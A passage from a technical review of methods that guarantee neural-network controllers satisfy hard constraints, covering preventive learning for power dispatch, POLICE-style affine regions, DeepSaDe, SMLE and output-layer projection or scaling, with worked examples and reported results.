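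In the running example it is easiest to begin with an absolute margin δ, taken off all four limits. At x = 1 with c = 1, the allowed interval for u is [−0.5, −0.2]. The margin shrinks it from both ends to [−0.5 + δ, −0.2 − δ], which is non-empty only if δ ≤ 0.15. The same happens at x = −1, and every other state has more room, so the largest absolute margin is 0.15. For a general region |x| ≤ c it is

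(0.5 − 0.2c)/2,

as long as c is above about 0.23 (below that, the next-state limits alone set the margin). It vanishes at c = 2.5, so preventive learning cannot start there, and Zhao and colleagues advise choosing a smaller input region in such cases.

For c = 1, each limit can be tightened by at most Δ = 20%, to |u| ≤ 0.4 and |x⁺| ≤ 0.8. The only action left at x = 1 is then −0.4. If the network clips its output to ±0.5, only the next-state limit needs a margin, and Δ rises to 30%.

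When all constraints are linear in x and u together, the best available slack is a concave function of x, because at the midpoint between two inputs, the average of their best actions has at least the average of their slacks. A concave function over a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, which is why the ends of the region set the margin. In one dimension, that means checking two points, but a grid with 99 separate loads has 2⁹⁹ corners. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the inner maximization over actions with its optimality conditions, under which each constraint is either met with equality or has a multiplier of zero. Encoding that choice with one binary variable per constraint turns the whole problem into a MILP, which took 0.2 seconds for a grid with 30 buses (nodes) and about 20 minutes for one with 300.

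Using one rate for all limits is simple but somewhat wasteful. Zhao and colleagues give a small network-flow problem in which three flows must add up to a load of at most 100, subject to

x₃ ≤ 70, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 90, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 90.

The largest common tightening rate is 37.5%, because the first two limits together must still let 100 units through. The third limit could be tightened by 51% without affecting the others. The paper leaves the choice of individual rates to future work because many combinations are equally good.

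### A network that stays within the room

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *DeepOPF+*, first tried to bound the network's prediction error and convert it into a margin. If every predicted generator output is within ε of its target, the flow on line i is off by at most kᵢε, where kᵢ is the sum, over all buses, of how strongly power injected at each bus affects that line. The largest kᵢ was 19 on the 30-bus grid and 299 on the 300-bus grid. With a margin of 30 megawatts on the worst line of the larger grid, the bound would require every generator prediction to be accurate to 0.1 megawatts. The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that all errors push the flow in the same direction and includes buses that have no generator.

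A larger obstacle was that they had no upper bound on ε. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the error for the hardest mapping a network of a given size might have to learn, which shows how much margin is necessary but not how much is enough for a guarantee. In the experiments they therefore chose rates between 0.5% and 7% by trial and tested the results on samples. On a 200-bus grid, a rate of 7% raised the share of feasible test answers from 63% to 100% and the average cost by 1.94%.

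The 2021 method does without the prediction error and works with the violation itself. For a network π trained with the limits tightened by Δ, let

ρ = max over x in D and all j of (gⱼ(x, π(x)) − (eⱼ − Δ|eⱼ|)) / |eⱼ|.

This is the worst-case violation of the tightened limits, relative to the size of each limit. If ρ ≤ Δ, the real limits hold everywhere in D, and the proof takes two lines. By the definition of ρ, for every x in D and every j,

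gⱼ(x, π(x)) ≤ eⱼ − Δ|eⱼ| + ρ|eⱼ|
= eⱼ − (Δ − ρ)|eⱼ| ≤ eⱼ.

The proof works for any tightening rate, provided the violation is no larger than that rate. For example, an engineer who tightens by 7% on a grid with Δ = 21.6% has to show that the violation is at most 7%.

To find a network with ρ ≤ Δ, Zhao and colleagues adjust the weights to minimize the worst-case violation. Each iteration solves the MILP encoding of the network to find the worst input, computes the gradient of the violation at that input with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step against it. By Danskin's theorem, this is the gradient of the worst-case violation if the worst input is unique. If the worst-case violation stays above Δ, the procedure doubles the width of every hidden layer and tries again.

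If the target is continuous, a wide enough network must exist, because ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But gradient descent may not find the right weights. Successful training proves that the width is sufficient, but training can also fail at a sufficient width because of a bad starting point, so the method cannot identify the smallest sufficient width unless it solves the whole problem to global optimality. In the power-grid experiments, the initial width was enough on every grid, so it was never doubled.

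The network from this step already has the guarantee, but its training does not reward low cost. On the 118-bus grid, its solutions cost 2.42% more than the optimum on average.

### Retraining on the worst input

The last step starts from a network trained in the usual way on solutions of the tightened problem. The loss combines a squared error with a penalty, as in the first section, but the targets are optimal solutions under the tightened limits, and the penalty charges for violations of those limits. Then the following loop begins:

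1. Solve a MILP for the input in D with the largest violation γ of the tightened limits.
2. If γ is at most the tightening rate, stop.
3. Otherwise draw 100 inputs around the worst one, changing each component by up to 1%, and solve the tightened problem for each of them and for the worst input itself.
4. Add these solutions to the training set and train until the network satisfies the real limits at all the new points, or for at most 200 passes through the data. Return to the start.

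Suppose the system in the running example has cost u², so the best action is the smallest permitted push. Tightening the next-state limit by 10% gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.9. For positive x, the best action is then −1.2·max(0, x − 0.75), which is −0.3 at x = 1. If the first round of training produces −0.7·max(0, x − 0.75), the worst input is x = 1, where the next state is 1.025. This exceeds the tightened limit by 0.125, more than the margin of 0.1, so the loop adds samples near x = 1 and retrains. If retraining raises the slope from 0.7 to 1, the next state at x = 1 falls to 0.95. This exceeds the tightened limit by 0.05, which is within the margin, so the loop stops.

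A network violates the tightened limits by at most η exactly when it satisfies the real ones. Training therefore stops when the network passes the check described in the previous section. Tightening the limits makes this check easier to pass, but the guarantee depends only on the check, so it holds however the network was trained.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop always stops, but only on the assumption that the network stays feasible in a small neighbourhood of every worst input found so far. Each round then adds a repaired neighbourhood, and finitely many of them cover D. The proof depends almost entirely on this assumption, but the loop tests only the sampled points of the latest neighbourhood, and retraining can undo an earlier repair. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice because the old samples stay in the training set and still count in the loss.

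Even if the assumption holds, the proof gives little indication of how many rounds are needed. Covering a load range from 100% to 130% of nominal with neighbourhoods of ±1% takes about 14 neighbourhoods per load, or around 10¹¹³ for 99 loads. The experiments needed at most 152 rounds, so the method evidently works for some other reason, probably because correcting the network at one corner of the region also improves it at many others.

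### Why linear constraints matter

The margin Δ and the violation γ both come from optimization problems that may be too large to solve exactly. If a solver stops early, its answer may be too high or too low. The safe error is an underestimate for Δ, because it leaves every input feasible, and an overestimate for γ.

If the constraints are linear and D is a polytope, both problems become MILPs, and a branch-and-bound solver maintains a bound from relaxed versions of the problem as it runs. Relaxation can underestimate Δ, which is a minimum, and overestimate γ, which is a maximum, but not the reverse. These errors can make an early bound too weak to prove anything, such as a margin of zero or a violation of 50%, but they cannot produce a false guarantee. As with the ReLU encoding, this holds only if the constants in the MILP are large enough.

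With general convex constraints, Zhao and colleagues warn that the solver may return only the best point it has found, so its estimates of Δ and the worst-case violation can err on the unsafe side. If it finds an input with a margin of 8%, Δ is at most 8% but may be smaller. If it finds an input with a violation of 3%, the worst case is at least 3% and may be much larger.

Underestimating the violation is worse than overestimating Δ. If the estimate of Δ is too high, some inputs have no solution under the tightened limits, so training lacks targets there and probably goes badly, but a sound check of the real limits would still detect the problem. If the estimate of the violation is too low, the error goes undetected and the procedure certifies an unsafe network. A designer with curved constraints should therefore put most of the effort into a sound upper bound on the violation. The verifiers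 in the previous section can supply such bounds, although they may be loose.

The cost function can have any shape, because the proof does not use it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a problem with 50 variables, linear constraints and a non-convex cost containing sines. A network trained with penalties gave feasible answers for 39.8% of the test inputs, and its worst-case violation was 68.3%. After retraining with limits tightened by 5%, the network had no violations anywhere in the region. Its cost was 0.34% above the reference solver's, and it ran 145 times faster.

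### Results on power dispatch

The main experiments concern DC optimal power flow, a linear approximation that grid operators widely use for the dispatch problem. Its linear constraints and quadratic cost suit the method well. Zhao and colleagues used three standard IEEE test grids. All the neural networks had three hidden layers, and the table gives the sizes used with 7% tightening.

| Grid | Loads | Generators | Lines | Units per hidden layer | Largest tightening Δ |
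|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 20 | 6 | 41 | 32, 16, 8 | 7.0% |
| 118-bus | 99 | 19 | 186 | 128, 64, 32 | 16.7% |
| 300-bus | 199 | 69 | 411 | 256, 128, 64 | 21.6% |

In the input region, each load varies independently between 100% and 130% of its default value. Each grid has 50,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, drawn uniformly from this region.

They first tested tightening without the retraining loop. On the 118-bus grid, a network trained on the real limits gave feasible answers in 54% of the test cases. The share rose to 81% with 1% tightening, 98.6% with 3%, 99.94% with 5% and 100% with 7%. At 7%, the networks for the other two grids also passed all 10,000 tests.

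Their worst-case violations were still 0.71% on the 30-bus grid, 44% on the 118-bus grid and 253% on the 300-bus grid. The worst inputs always had every load at its minimum or maximum. Uniform sampling almost never produces such points, because the chance that 99 independent loads all fall within 1% of either end of their ranges is about 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

The retraining loop removed these violations. For the full load range and a tightening of 7%, the final networks' solutions cost 0.03%, 0.43% and 0.07% more than the optimum on the three grids, in order of size. Zhao and colleagues then split the load range at 115% and trained separate networks for light and heavy load. The next table compares methods under heavy load, with the 118-bus result before the slash and the 300-bus result after it. The feasibility and violation figures describe the raw network outputs, while cost and speed include any repair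 a method needs afterwards.

| Method | Feasible tests | Worst-case violation | Extra cost | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, then projection | 55% / 78% | 45% / 443% | 0.21% / 0.08% | 125 / 98 |
| Penalty, then gradient correction | 55% / 83% | 43% / 348% | 0.24% / 0.07% | 124 / 102 |
| Network gives a solver its starting point | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2.3 / 1.1 |
| Mapping into the feasible set from an interior point | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 0.39% / 0.06% | 16 / 2.7 |
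| Tightening by 3%, with retraining | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 0.19% / 0.03% | 226 / 136 |
| Tightening by 7%, with retraining | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 0.41% / 0.06% | 228 / 138 |

On the 30-bus grid under heavy load, the two penalty methods gave feasible solutions in 88% and 93% of the tests, and the networks trained against tightened constraints did so in all of them.

The paper's summary reports an extra cost below 0.19% and a speed-up of up to 228 times, but these figures come from different networks. The network that is 228 times faster costs 0.41% more than the optimum. This mismatch hardly matters here, because the network with 3% tightening is 226 times faster and costs 0.19% more than the optimum. The speed-ups are relative to Pypower, an open-source Python solver that took about 125 milliseconds per problem on the 118-bus grid, and would be smaller relative to a faster solver.

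Tightening the constraints less lowers cost but takes more training effort. The 7% networks needed at most 52 rounds of retraining, and the two 30-bus networks that each cover half the load range needed none. At 3% there is less room for error, so Zhao and colleagues used layers about 40% to 90% wider, and retraining took up to 152 rounds.

Tightening adds relatively little to the cost of dispatch, because a grid must pay for nearly all of its energy whatever the margins are, and tightening only changes which plants supply some of it. The relative increase is larger in the running example. With cost u² and c = 1, the average cost over the region is 0.0022 under the real next-state limit. It rises to 0.0075 with 10% tightening, more than three times as much, and to about sixteen times as much with the full 30%. These amounts are small in absolute terms, but a margin raises cost proportionally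 more for a controller that should do nothing most of the time than for one that is always working.

Preparation took between 189 and 231 hours for the 300-bus grid, compared with 10 to 13 hours for the 118-bus grid and under an hour for the 30-bus grid. The search for a sufficient network size took 178 hours of the 300-bus total. The retraining loop does not use the weights from that search, and its stopping test provides the guarantee. An engineer willing to guess a width could therefore skip the search and enlarge the network only if retraining stalls.

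The guarantee also holds only for one grid with fixed lines and limits. Zhao and colleagues argue that a week of preparation is acceptable because a grid's layout changes only over months or years. But a single line out of service changes the constraints, and the proof would not cover the changed grid. They also concede that a dispatch satisfying the DC model may violate the full physics of the grid, for example because the DC model ignores line losses.

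### The full physics of the grid

The full problem, AC optimal power flow, includes voltages, reactive power and losses. Its constraints contain products of voltages and currents and are not convex, so the argument about safe bounds no longer applies directly. Giraud and colleagues still aim to control the worst case during training, but they replace both the margin and the search for worst inputs with a sound upper bound ν̄ₙ on the violation of each limit n over all of D. They add the average of these bounds to the training loss. Linear relaxation makes the bounds quick to compute and differentiable, and training needs no MILP. Even a loose bound is at least as large as the true violation, so reducing it far enough also reduces the true violation.

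To bound the physics, they replace each non-linear operation by linear pieces on the safe side. The magnitude of a current with real part a and imaginary part b, for instance, satisfies

√(a² + b²) ≤ max(|a|, |b|) + (√2 − 1)·min(|a|, |b|),

and the right-hand side is at most about 8% too large. For a product of a voltage v and a current i with known lower limits v₁ and i₁, the inequality (v − v₁)(i − i₁) ≥ 0 rearranges to

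vi ≥ v₁i + i₁v − v₁i₁,

which is linear in v and i. Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure (the McCormick relaxation). Its largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges, so narrower ranges give much better bounds. This determines the training schedule. The first 50 passes through the data use an ordinary loss, the next 250 also penalize the bounds on voltages and currents, and the bounds on generator power come in only after that, when the ranges that feed the products have narrowed.

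After training, α,β-CROWN certifies the result. The verifier can only check whether the violation stays below a given threshold, so a search finds the lowest threshold it can prove. A query that times out counts as unproven, which keeps the final upper bound sound.

Giraud and colleagues tried two kinds of network on grids with 57 to 793 buses, for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The power network predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. That solver is iterative, so the verifier cannot propagate bounds through it, and the worst-case penalties cover only generator power and generator voltages. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, from which all other quantities follow by formula, so the verifier can check every limit. It is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the conventional solver, while the power network is 40 to 140 times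 faster. However, the voltage network's predictions imply slightly different demands from the real ones. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system, so the balance of supply and demand is no longer a hard constraint.

The penalties on the bounds reduced the violations but did not eliminate them all. For the power networks, the certified worst-case violation of generator power limits fell by at least 55%. The violation of generator voltage limits fell to at most 0.1 per unit (a tenth of nominal voltage), and to zero on the 118-bus grid. An operator therefore knows how large the violations can be, but for most of these networks has no proof that every limit holds. Preventive learning provides that proof, but for a simpler model and smaller grids.

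*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) also applies tightening to the AC problem. It describes a network that produces a series of operating points, and it bounds how far any of them can violate a constraint. Tightening the constraints during training by at least that bound is meant to make the points feasible for the real problem. The method simplifies training by using a linear approximation of the power-flow equations, so the margin must cover the approximation's error as well as the network's. If the bound depends on the trained weights, it must be recomputed after training with the tighter limits, because the new network's worst-case violation may be different.

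## Choosing weights so that the constraint holds on the region

Preventive learning leaves the weights unrestricted during training and uses a MILP to determine when the limits hold. Other methods restrict the weights during training so that a much smaller calculation can prove the constraint over the whole region. Their controllers solve no optimization problem and need no correction at run time. The calculation is small because these methods simplify part of the network, which also limits what the controller can do.

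### Making the network affine on a region

A ReLU network is affine on any region where none of its units switches. Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *POLICE*, bring this about on a chosen polytope by shifting the biases. Let the polytope have vertices v₁, …, v_P, and let Hₚ be the value of one first-layer unit at vₚ, before the max. Set s = 1 if at least half of these values are positive, and s = −1 otherwise. The method adds

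c = s · max over p of max(0, −s·Hₚ)

to the unit's bias, which is the smallest shift that brings every vertex to the side chosen by the vote. An affine function that is non-negative at all vertices is non-negative on the whole polytope, so the unit is now either on or off throughout. The first layer is therefore affine there, and the same step works for the second layer with the images of the vertices, and so on to the last. Training recomputes the shifts at every step and passes gradients through them. At the end, the final shifts become part of the stored biases, so the trained network runs as fast as an unmodified one.

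On D = [−1, 1], the two-unit controller −0.4·max(0, x) + 0.4·max(0, −x) equals −0.4x. Before the max is applied, each unit has the value 1 at one vertex and −1 at the other, so the vote gives s = 1 and the shift is 1. The units become max(0, x + 1) and max(0, 1 − x), which equal x + 1 and 1 − x on D. With the old output weights, the controller becomes −0.8x, which breaks the actuator limit at x = 1. Further training has to change the output weights, for example to −0.2 and 0.2, which restores −0.4x.

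Balestriero and LeCun describe matching signs at the vertices as both necessary and sufficient for a network to be affine. This example shows that matching signs are not necessary, since the original controller equals −0.4x everywhere even though both units switch at 0. The method can therefore change a network that was already affine and safe.

### Why the vertices are enough

POLICE on its own guarantees only that the network is affine. In *CAffNet*, Zhao and colleagues accordingly list it as a method for equality constraints. Inequalities need one more step. Every point x of a bounded polytope is a weighted average Σₚ αₚvₚ of its vertices, with weights αₚ that are non-negative and add up to 1. If π is affine on D and g is convex in x and u together, then

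g(x, π(x)) ≤ Σₚ αₚ·g(vₚ, π(vₚ)).

If the limits hold at the vertices, then the right-hand side is at most zero, so the limits hold everywhere in D. The argument works only if D is bounded, because an unbounded region contains points that are not averages of its vertices.

In the running example with c = 1, the proof only requires checking that π(1) lies in [−0.5, −0.2] and π(−1) lies in [0.2, 0.5]. Checking the endpoints would not be enough if the constraint were convex only in u. For example, the rule u = −0.4x satisfies (1.5 + x)u ≤ 0.2 at both ends of D but violates it at x = −0.75, where the left-hand side is 0.225. Constraints of the form A(x)u ≤ b(x) can fail in this way whenever A varies with x.

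### What affinity costs

A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ vertices, and the computation POLICE requires grows in proportion to that number. With 20 inputs, the box has about a million vertices. Balestriero and LeCun found that training steps were 1.4 to 6.6 times slower than normal on networks with up to 3,072 inputs, but their region was a simplex (the generalization of a triangle), which has only n + 1 vertices. A user could enclose a box in a simplex, but the network would then have to be affine on the whole simplex. With ten inputs, the obvious choice, which shares a corner with the box, has about 2,800 times the box's volume.

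For boxes and affine limits, a better method computes the shift without listing the vertices. Once the earlier layers are affine on D, the value of each unit before the max is a known affine function, and the formula used for linear relaxation gives its extremes over a box. The sign s can come from the value at the centre instead of the majority vote, which Balestriero and LeCun say is an arbitrary choice. The method then takes roughly as much computation as n + 1 runs of the network.

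The loss of flexibility is harder to avoid. If the guarantee covers all of D, the controller must be a single affine rule on D, which an engineer could write down without training. With c = 1 and cost u², the lowest-cost affine rule is −0.2x. Its average cost is 0.0133, six times the 0.0022 that a rule with a kink achieves under the same limits.

The loss grows with the region. At c = 2, the actuator limit restricts the slope of an affine rule to 0.25, so the state shrinks by at most 5% per step. Starting from x = 2, it is still 1.26 after nine steps, whereas the rule −1.2x, clipped to ±0.5, brings it to zero in that time. At c = 2.5, the only affine rule that satisfies the constraints is −0.2x, which keeps the state inside the region but never changes it.

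### A buffer in front of a forbidden boundary

POLICE is more useful when the affine region is a small part of the operating range. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, use it this way in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a reward. Their robot has a state s in a bounded polytope S, and the state must satisfy one affine limit, Cs ≤ d. The dynamics ṡ = f(s, a), where a is the action, are deterministic but may be a black box that the user can only query. The method makes the controller affine in a buffer of width r,

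B = {s in S : d − r ≤ Cs ≤ d},

and trains it to stop Cs from rising there. A trajectory that starts on the safe side has to cross the buffer before it can break the limit. Outside the buffer, the network can be as non-linear as training makes it.

The proof allows for real dynamics that are not affine. Suppose some affine model predicts the rate of change of Cs to within ε, for every state in the buffer and every permitted action. If the true rate is at most −2ε at each vertex of the buffer, the model's rate is at most −ε there. By the vertex argument, the model's rate is then at most −ε throughout the buffer, so the true rate is at most zero throughout. The user needs to know ε but not the model.

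Boundedness gives the buffer finitely many vertices and ensures that some finite ε exists. The theorem covers only trajectories that stay in S, so its guarantee does not apply to a robot that leaves S through another side.

For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the buffer must be wide enough that no step can jump over it. In the running example, with only the limit x ≤ 1, a step from below the buffer can raise the state by at most 0.2(1 − r) + 0.5. This must not exceed r, so r is at least 7/12. The buffer then runs from 5/12 to 1, which is exactly the range where the upper next-state limit restricts the action. The model is exact, so ε = 0, and the remaining conditions are u ≤ −0.2 at x = 1 and u ≤ −1/12 at x = 5/12. The second condition is much stricter than necessary, because every action the actuator can deliver at x = 5/12 keeps the next state within the limit. If the real system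 deviates from the affine model by up to 0.02 per step, the condition at x = 1 becomes u ≤ −0.24, and the buffer must start at 0.4.

The weak point is the estimate of ε. Bouvier and colleagues suggest estimating it by fitting an affine model to data, and they note that the guarantee is valid only if the estimate is at least as large as the true value. The samples may not include the point with the largest error, so the user needs to add a margin to the estimate or bound how quickly f changes between samples.

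Solving a linear problem before training shows whether any controller can meet the conditions. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on simulations of an inverted pendulum and a robotic arm with seven degrees of freedom. They report that, on the arm, the method did better than all the baselines in both constraint satisfaction and reward.

The method requires the action to affect the rate of change of Cs directly. A limit on a robot's position qualifies if the controller sets the robot's velocity, but not if it sets the acceleration, because a robot that reaches a wall at speed cannot stop instantly. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), the same researchers use the affine region to slow the system down before it reaches the boundary. They prove that such controllers respect the limit in deterministic systems and demonstrate the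 method on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

### Several regions at once

The lower limit x ≥ −1 needs a second buffer, from −1 to −5/12, but POLICE can handle only one region. If the same units are on in both buffers, the network is affine on both buffers and everything between them, which in the example is all of D again.

*mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) therefore gives each region its own pattern of active units. Shifting the biases is no longer enough. Suppose a unit wx + b with w > 0 has to be on over [0, 1] and off over [2, 3]. The first condition requires b ≥ 0 and the second requires b ≤ −3w, so no bias meets both. A negative weight can meet both, for instance w = −1 with b = 1.5.

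Finding the best patterns and weights together is NP-hard, so Ataei and colleagues first choose each region's pattern by a vote or an average over its vertices, flipping a few signs if two regions end up with the same pattern. A small convex program for each layer then finds the smallest change to weights and biases that produces the chosen patterns.

Using several regions would restore some of the controller's flexibility. With c = 2, an engineer could split D near ±0.42 and let the network learn the clipped rule, which is affine on each of the three pieces. But the regions must be disjoint, which leaves gaps without a guarantee. Ataei and colleagues placed two squares within ten times machine precision of each other and suggest that a system moving in discrete steps would skip over the gap, which is likely but not certain. A bound on the network's slope would cover the gap.

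Their experiments also show that a network can be exactly affine on a region but meet the constraint there only to within a tolerance. They fitted sin x on an interval with two constrained parts. The output had to equal a constant on one part and stay at or below −0.5 on the other. The network was exactly affine on both. A penalty at the vertices reduced the violation from 0.026 to 0.0008, while the mean squared error outside the constrained parts rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072. For an inequality, tightening the limit by slightly more than the tolerance removes the remaining violation.

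Enforcement added about 5% to 25% to the training time in the classification and regression examples. Ataei and colleagues apply it at most once per pass through the data, whereas POLICE recomputes its shifts for every batch. The time per application rises steeply with depth and width, and Ataei and colleagues timed it only on networks with up to eight layers and 64 units per layer.

### Output weights from a logical solver

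DeepSaDe, the method of Goyal and colleagues, keeps the hidden layers non-linear and enforces the constraint through the weights of the output layer. Interval arithmetic propagates the input box D through the hidden layers to find a box that contains every possible value of the last hidden layer. This step requires finite bounds on every input. If the constraint mentions some of the inputs, extra connections copy them unchanged to the last hidden layer. The output layer is then an affine function on a known box, and any output weights that satisfy the constraint on that whole box also satisfy it for every input in D.

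A MaxSMT solver can find such weights. It takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, some hard and some soft, and looks for values that meet all the hard ones and as many soft ones as possible. Here the constraint is hard, and each soft condition asks for a training example's prediction to be close to its target. Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and the current box for the last hidden layer.
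2. Try several step lengths along the gradient for the output weights, longest first, and take the first that satisfies the constraint on the box.
3. If none does, let the solver search near the old weights, on the side to which the gradient points. If that also fails, flip the gradient's signs at random and try again with the next batch.
4. Save the network if it is the best so far on validation data.
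5. Update the hidden layers by ordinary gradient descent.

The last two steps must run in this order. Step 5 changes the hidden layers, which changes the box, so the guarantee no longer holds until step 6 restores it.

This approach rejects some safe controllers, as the running example shows. The proof lets the hidden units take any values in their box, whatever x is. At x = 1 every combination of those values must give an action in [−0.5, −0.2], so the hidden units can change the action by at most 0.3 over all of D. Any further variation must come from an affine term in the copied input, such as −0.35x. The controller −0.4h₁ + 0.4h₂ is safe but fails this test because its hidden units can change the action by 0.8. At c = 2.5 the hidden units cannot change the action at all, which leaves −0.2x, the same rule as with POLICE.

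In return, the constraints can be nearly any logical formula the solver can handle, including non-convex ones. Goyal and colleagues tested five tasks, none of which involved control. Household expenses had to stay within income, and the loan model had to refuse applicants with a low salary and no credit history. Songs by the Beatles had to be classified as rock or pop. The labels for four images of digits had to add up to more than 10, and a ranking of sushi had to be consistent. The comparison network in the table uses a penalty for violations, except on the digit task, where it is a plain network.

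| Task | Examples | Measure | DeepSaDe | Comparison | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses | 41,417 | squared error | 38.4 | 30.5 | 28 h vs 4 min |
| Loans | 492 | accuracy | 80.0% | 80.2% | 7 min vs 45 s |
| Music genre | 793 | accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% | 1.8 h vs 2 min |
| Four digits | 20,000 | all labels correct | 6.6% | 23.9% | 63 h vs 54 min |
| Sushi ranking | 4,926 | all labels correct | 11.1% | 4.1% | 4.9 h vs 5 min |

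The differences on loans and music are not statistically significant. On household expenses, Goyal and colleagues call the result slightly worse, although the error is 26% higher. Performance drops most on the digits. On the sushi task, DeepSaDe did better than the penalty method, which met the constraint on the test set only when the penalty weight was so high that the network stopped fitting the data.

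On music, 99.97% of one penalty network's predictions obeyed the rule, yet a verifier found a counterexample close to 42% of the songs.

Training took roughly 10 to 500 times longer than for the comparison networks, and the networks were small, with 10 to 14 units in the last hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues concede that their interval bounds are very wide. Tighter bounds would give the solver more weights to choose from.

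### Clipping the last hidden layer

DeepSaDe has to accept whatever box interval arithmetic produces. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, impose the box instead. Their network computes a vector h(x) with hidden layers of any size, clips it between two simple functions, and applies an affine output layer:

z = max(lo(x), min(hi(x), h(x))), u = Wz + b.

Training adjusts lo and hi along with the other weights. As long as lo(x) ≤ hi(x), z lies between them whatever h outputs, so the proof can ignore the main network. It only has to show that no x in D and no z between lo(x) and hi(x) lead to a forbidden output. If lo and hi are affine and the constraints are linear, one linear program per limit is enough to check this. A point that fails the check doesn't prove that the controller violates a constraint, because the actual network may never produce that z.

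Suppose that z is the action in the running example. The upper and lower lines must then stay within [0.2, 0.5] at x = −1 and within [−0.5, −0.2] at x = 1. The widest possible band is −0.35x ± 0.15, which is 0.3 wide, as with DeepSaDe. At x = 0 the network can output actions between −0.15 and 0.15, although the constraints allow −0.5 to 0.5. Constant bounds cannot satisfy the constraints, because the intervals at x = −1 and x = 1 do not overlap. More complex bounds could follow the feasible set more closely, but they make the check harder.

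Constant bounds have the advantage of confining z for every input, so a fixed limit such as |u| ≤ 0.5 holds even outside D. With affine bounds, the proof depends on D being bounded.

Training alternates between ordinary gradient steps and repairs. Each repair searches for the pair (x, z) that violates the limits most, then makes the smallest change to the output layer that removes the violation. After the last gradient step, repairs continue until the search finds no violation, and the guarantee holds only then. Francobaldi and Lombardi have no proof that this process ends, so they cap the number of repairs. All the networks in their experiments finished within the cap.

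The experiments covered nine synthetic regression tasks, 25 time series with a limit on how much consecutive forecasts could differ, and five data sets in which certain labels were not allowed to occur together. They compared SMLE with two alternatives. The first corrects the training labels and then trains normally, which does not guarantee the property. On the synthetic tasks, its networks violated the strictest properties on more than half of the test examples. The second corrects each output at run time, which does guarantee the property but made computation up to about 8,000 times slower on the hardest labelling problems. SMLE roughly doubled the running time.

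In most cases SMLE was about as accurate as the alternatives, and on the labelling tasks it was sometimes better. On the synthetic tasks, its accuracy fell as the properties became stricter. Across settings, it explained about 82% of the variance on the synthetic tasks and 95% to 96% on the time series. Francobaldi and Lombardi call the extra computation in training noticeable, but it depends little on the size of the main network because the repairs don't involve that network.

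The formulas account for solver tolerances but not for all floating-point errors. Since the smallest repair puts the output exactly on the limit, an engineer using the method should tighten the limits slightly before training.

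## Output layers with a closed formula

POLICE, DeepSaDe and SMLE restrict the network so that a small calculation can prove the constraint. An enforcement layer instead corrects each output as the controller runs, without restricting the network. If z is the network's raw output at x, the layer returns an action u = P(x, z) that lies in the feasible set F(x) for every z. The guarantee then holds for all weights, during and after training, so the engineer doesn't have to verify the network, only show that the layer works at every x in D.

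### Clamping and projection onto one half-space

If the limits form a box, l(x) ≤ u ≤ h(x), the layer can clamp each component separately:

u = max(l(x), min(h(x), z)).

This is the nearest point of the box. With a single action, affine limits always reduce to an interval, so a clamp is enough for the running example. For c = 1, clamping the output to the allowed interval makes any network safe on D. At x = 1, the clamp changes a raw output of 0.3 to −0.2.

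Clamping can slow training, however. At x = 1, every raw output above −0.2 produces the same action, so the loss has zero gradient for those outputs. If the best action there were −0.3, the network could learn it only from neighbouring states. Adding a small penalty for how far the raw output exceeds the bound restores a gradient.

A limit a·u ≤ b that couples several actions allows a half-space, the part of space on one side of a flat surface. The nearest point has a simple formula:

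P(z) = z − a·max(0, a·z − b)/‖a‖².

Suppose two generators with outputs u₁ and u₂ share a line that carries at most 10 megawatts, so u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10. A raw output of (7, 5) exceeds the limit by 2, so the formula subtracts 1 from each output, which gives (6, 4).

Applying the formula to one limit after another can fail. If the second generator must also produce at least 6, the next step raises its output from 4 to 6, which brings the total back to 12. The point nearest to (7, 5) that satisfies both limits is (4, 6), but projecting (7, 5) onto either half-space alone does not give that point.

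### Scaling a step from an interior point

One way to handle many limits at once is to give up on the nearest point. Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, start from a known point p inside the feasible set and move from there towards the raw output, in the direction r = z − p. For limits aᵢ·u ≤ bᵢ, the longest allowed step is

ᾱ = min over i with aᵢ·r > 0 of (bᵢ − aᵢ·p)/(aᵢ·r),

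and the layer returns p + min(1, ᾱ)·r. In a convex set, the whole segment from p to the boundary is feasible. The layer therefore leaves feasible outputs unchanged and pulls the others back along a straight line to the boundary. With n outputs and m linear limits, this takes on the order of nm operations.

In another version, the network supplies the direction r and a number s, and the layer returns p + σ(s)·ᾱ·r, where σ is a smooth function with values between 0 and 1. Outputs then lie strictly inside the set, so the gradient may become small but does not vanish as it does with a clamp. Gauge maps, which are closely related, take a point v from the box [−1, 1]ⁿ and return p + ‖v‖∞·ᾱ(v)·v, where ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the components of v and ᾱ(v) is the longest step in the direction v. This maps the box exactly onto a bounded feasible set.

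The layer's output depends on p. In the two-generator example, the constraints are u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10, u₂ ≥ 6 and u₁ ≥ 0. For a raw output of (7, 7), the layer returns (3, 7) if p = (2, 7) and (2.2, 7.8) if p = (1, 8). The feasible point nearest to the raw output is (4, 6).

The advantage of scaling is the range of constraints it can handle, because finding where a line leaves a convex set is much easier than finding the nearest point of the set. Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, allow any combination of four types:

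- linear limits, including equalities;
- convex quadratic limits, where ᾱ is the root of a quadratic equation;
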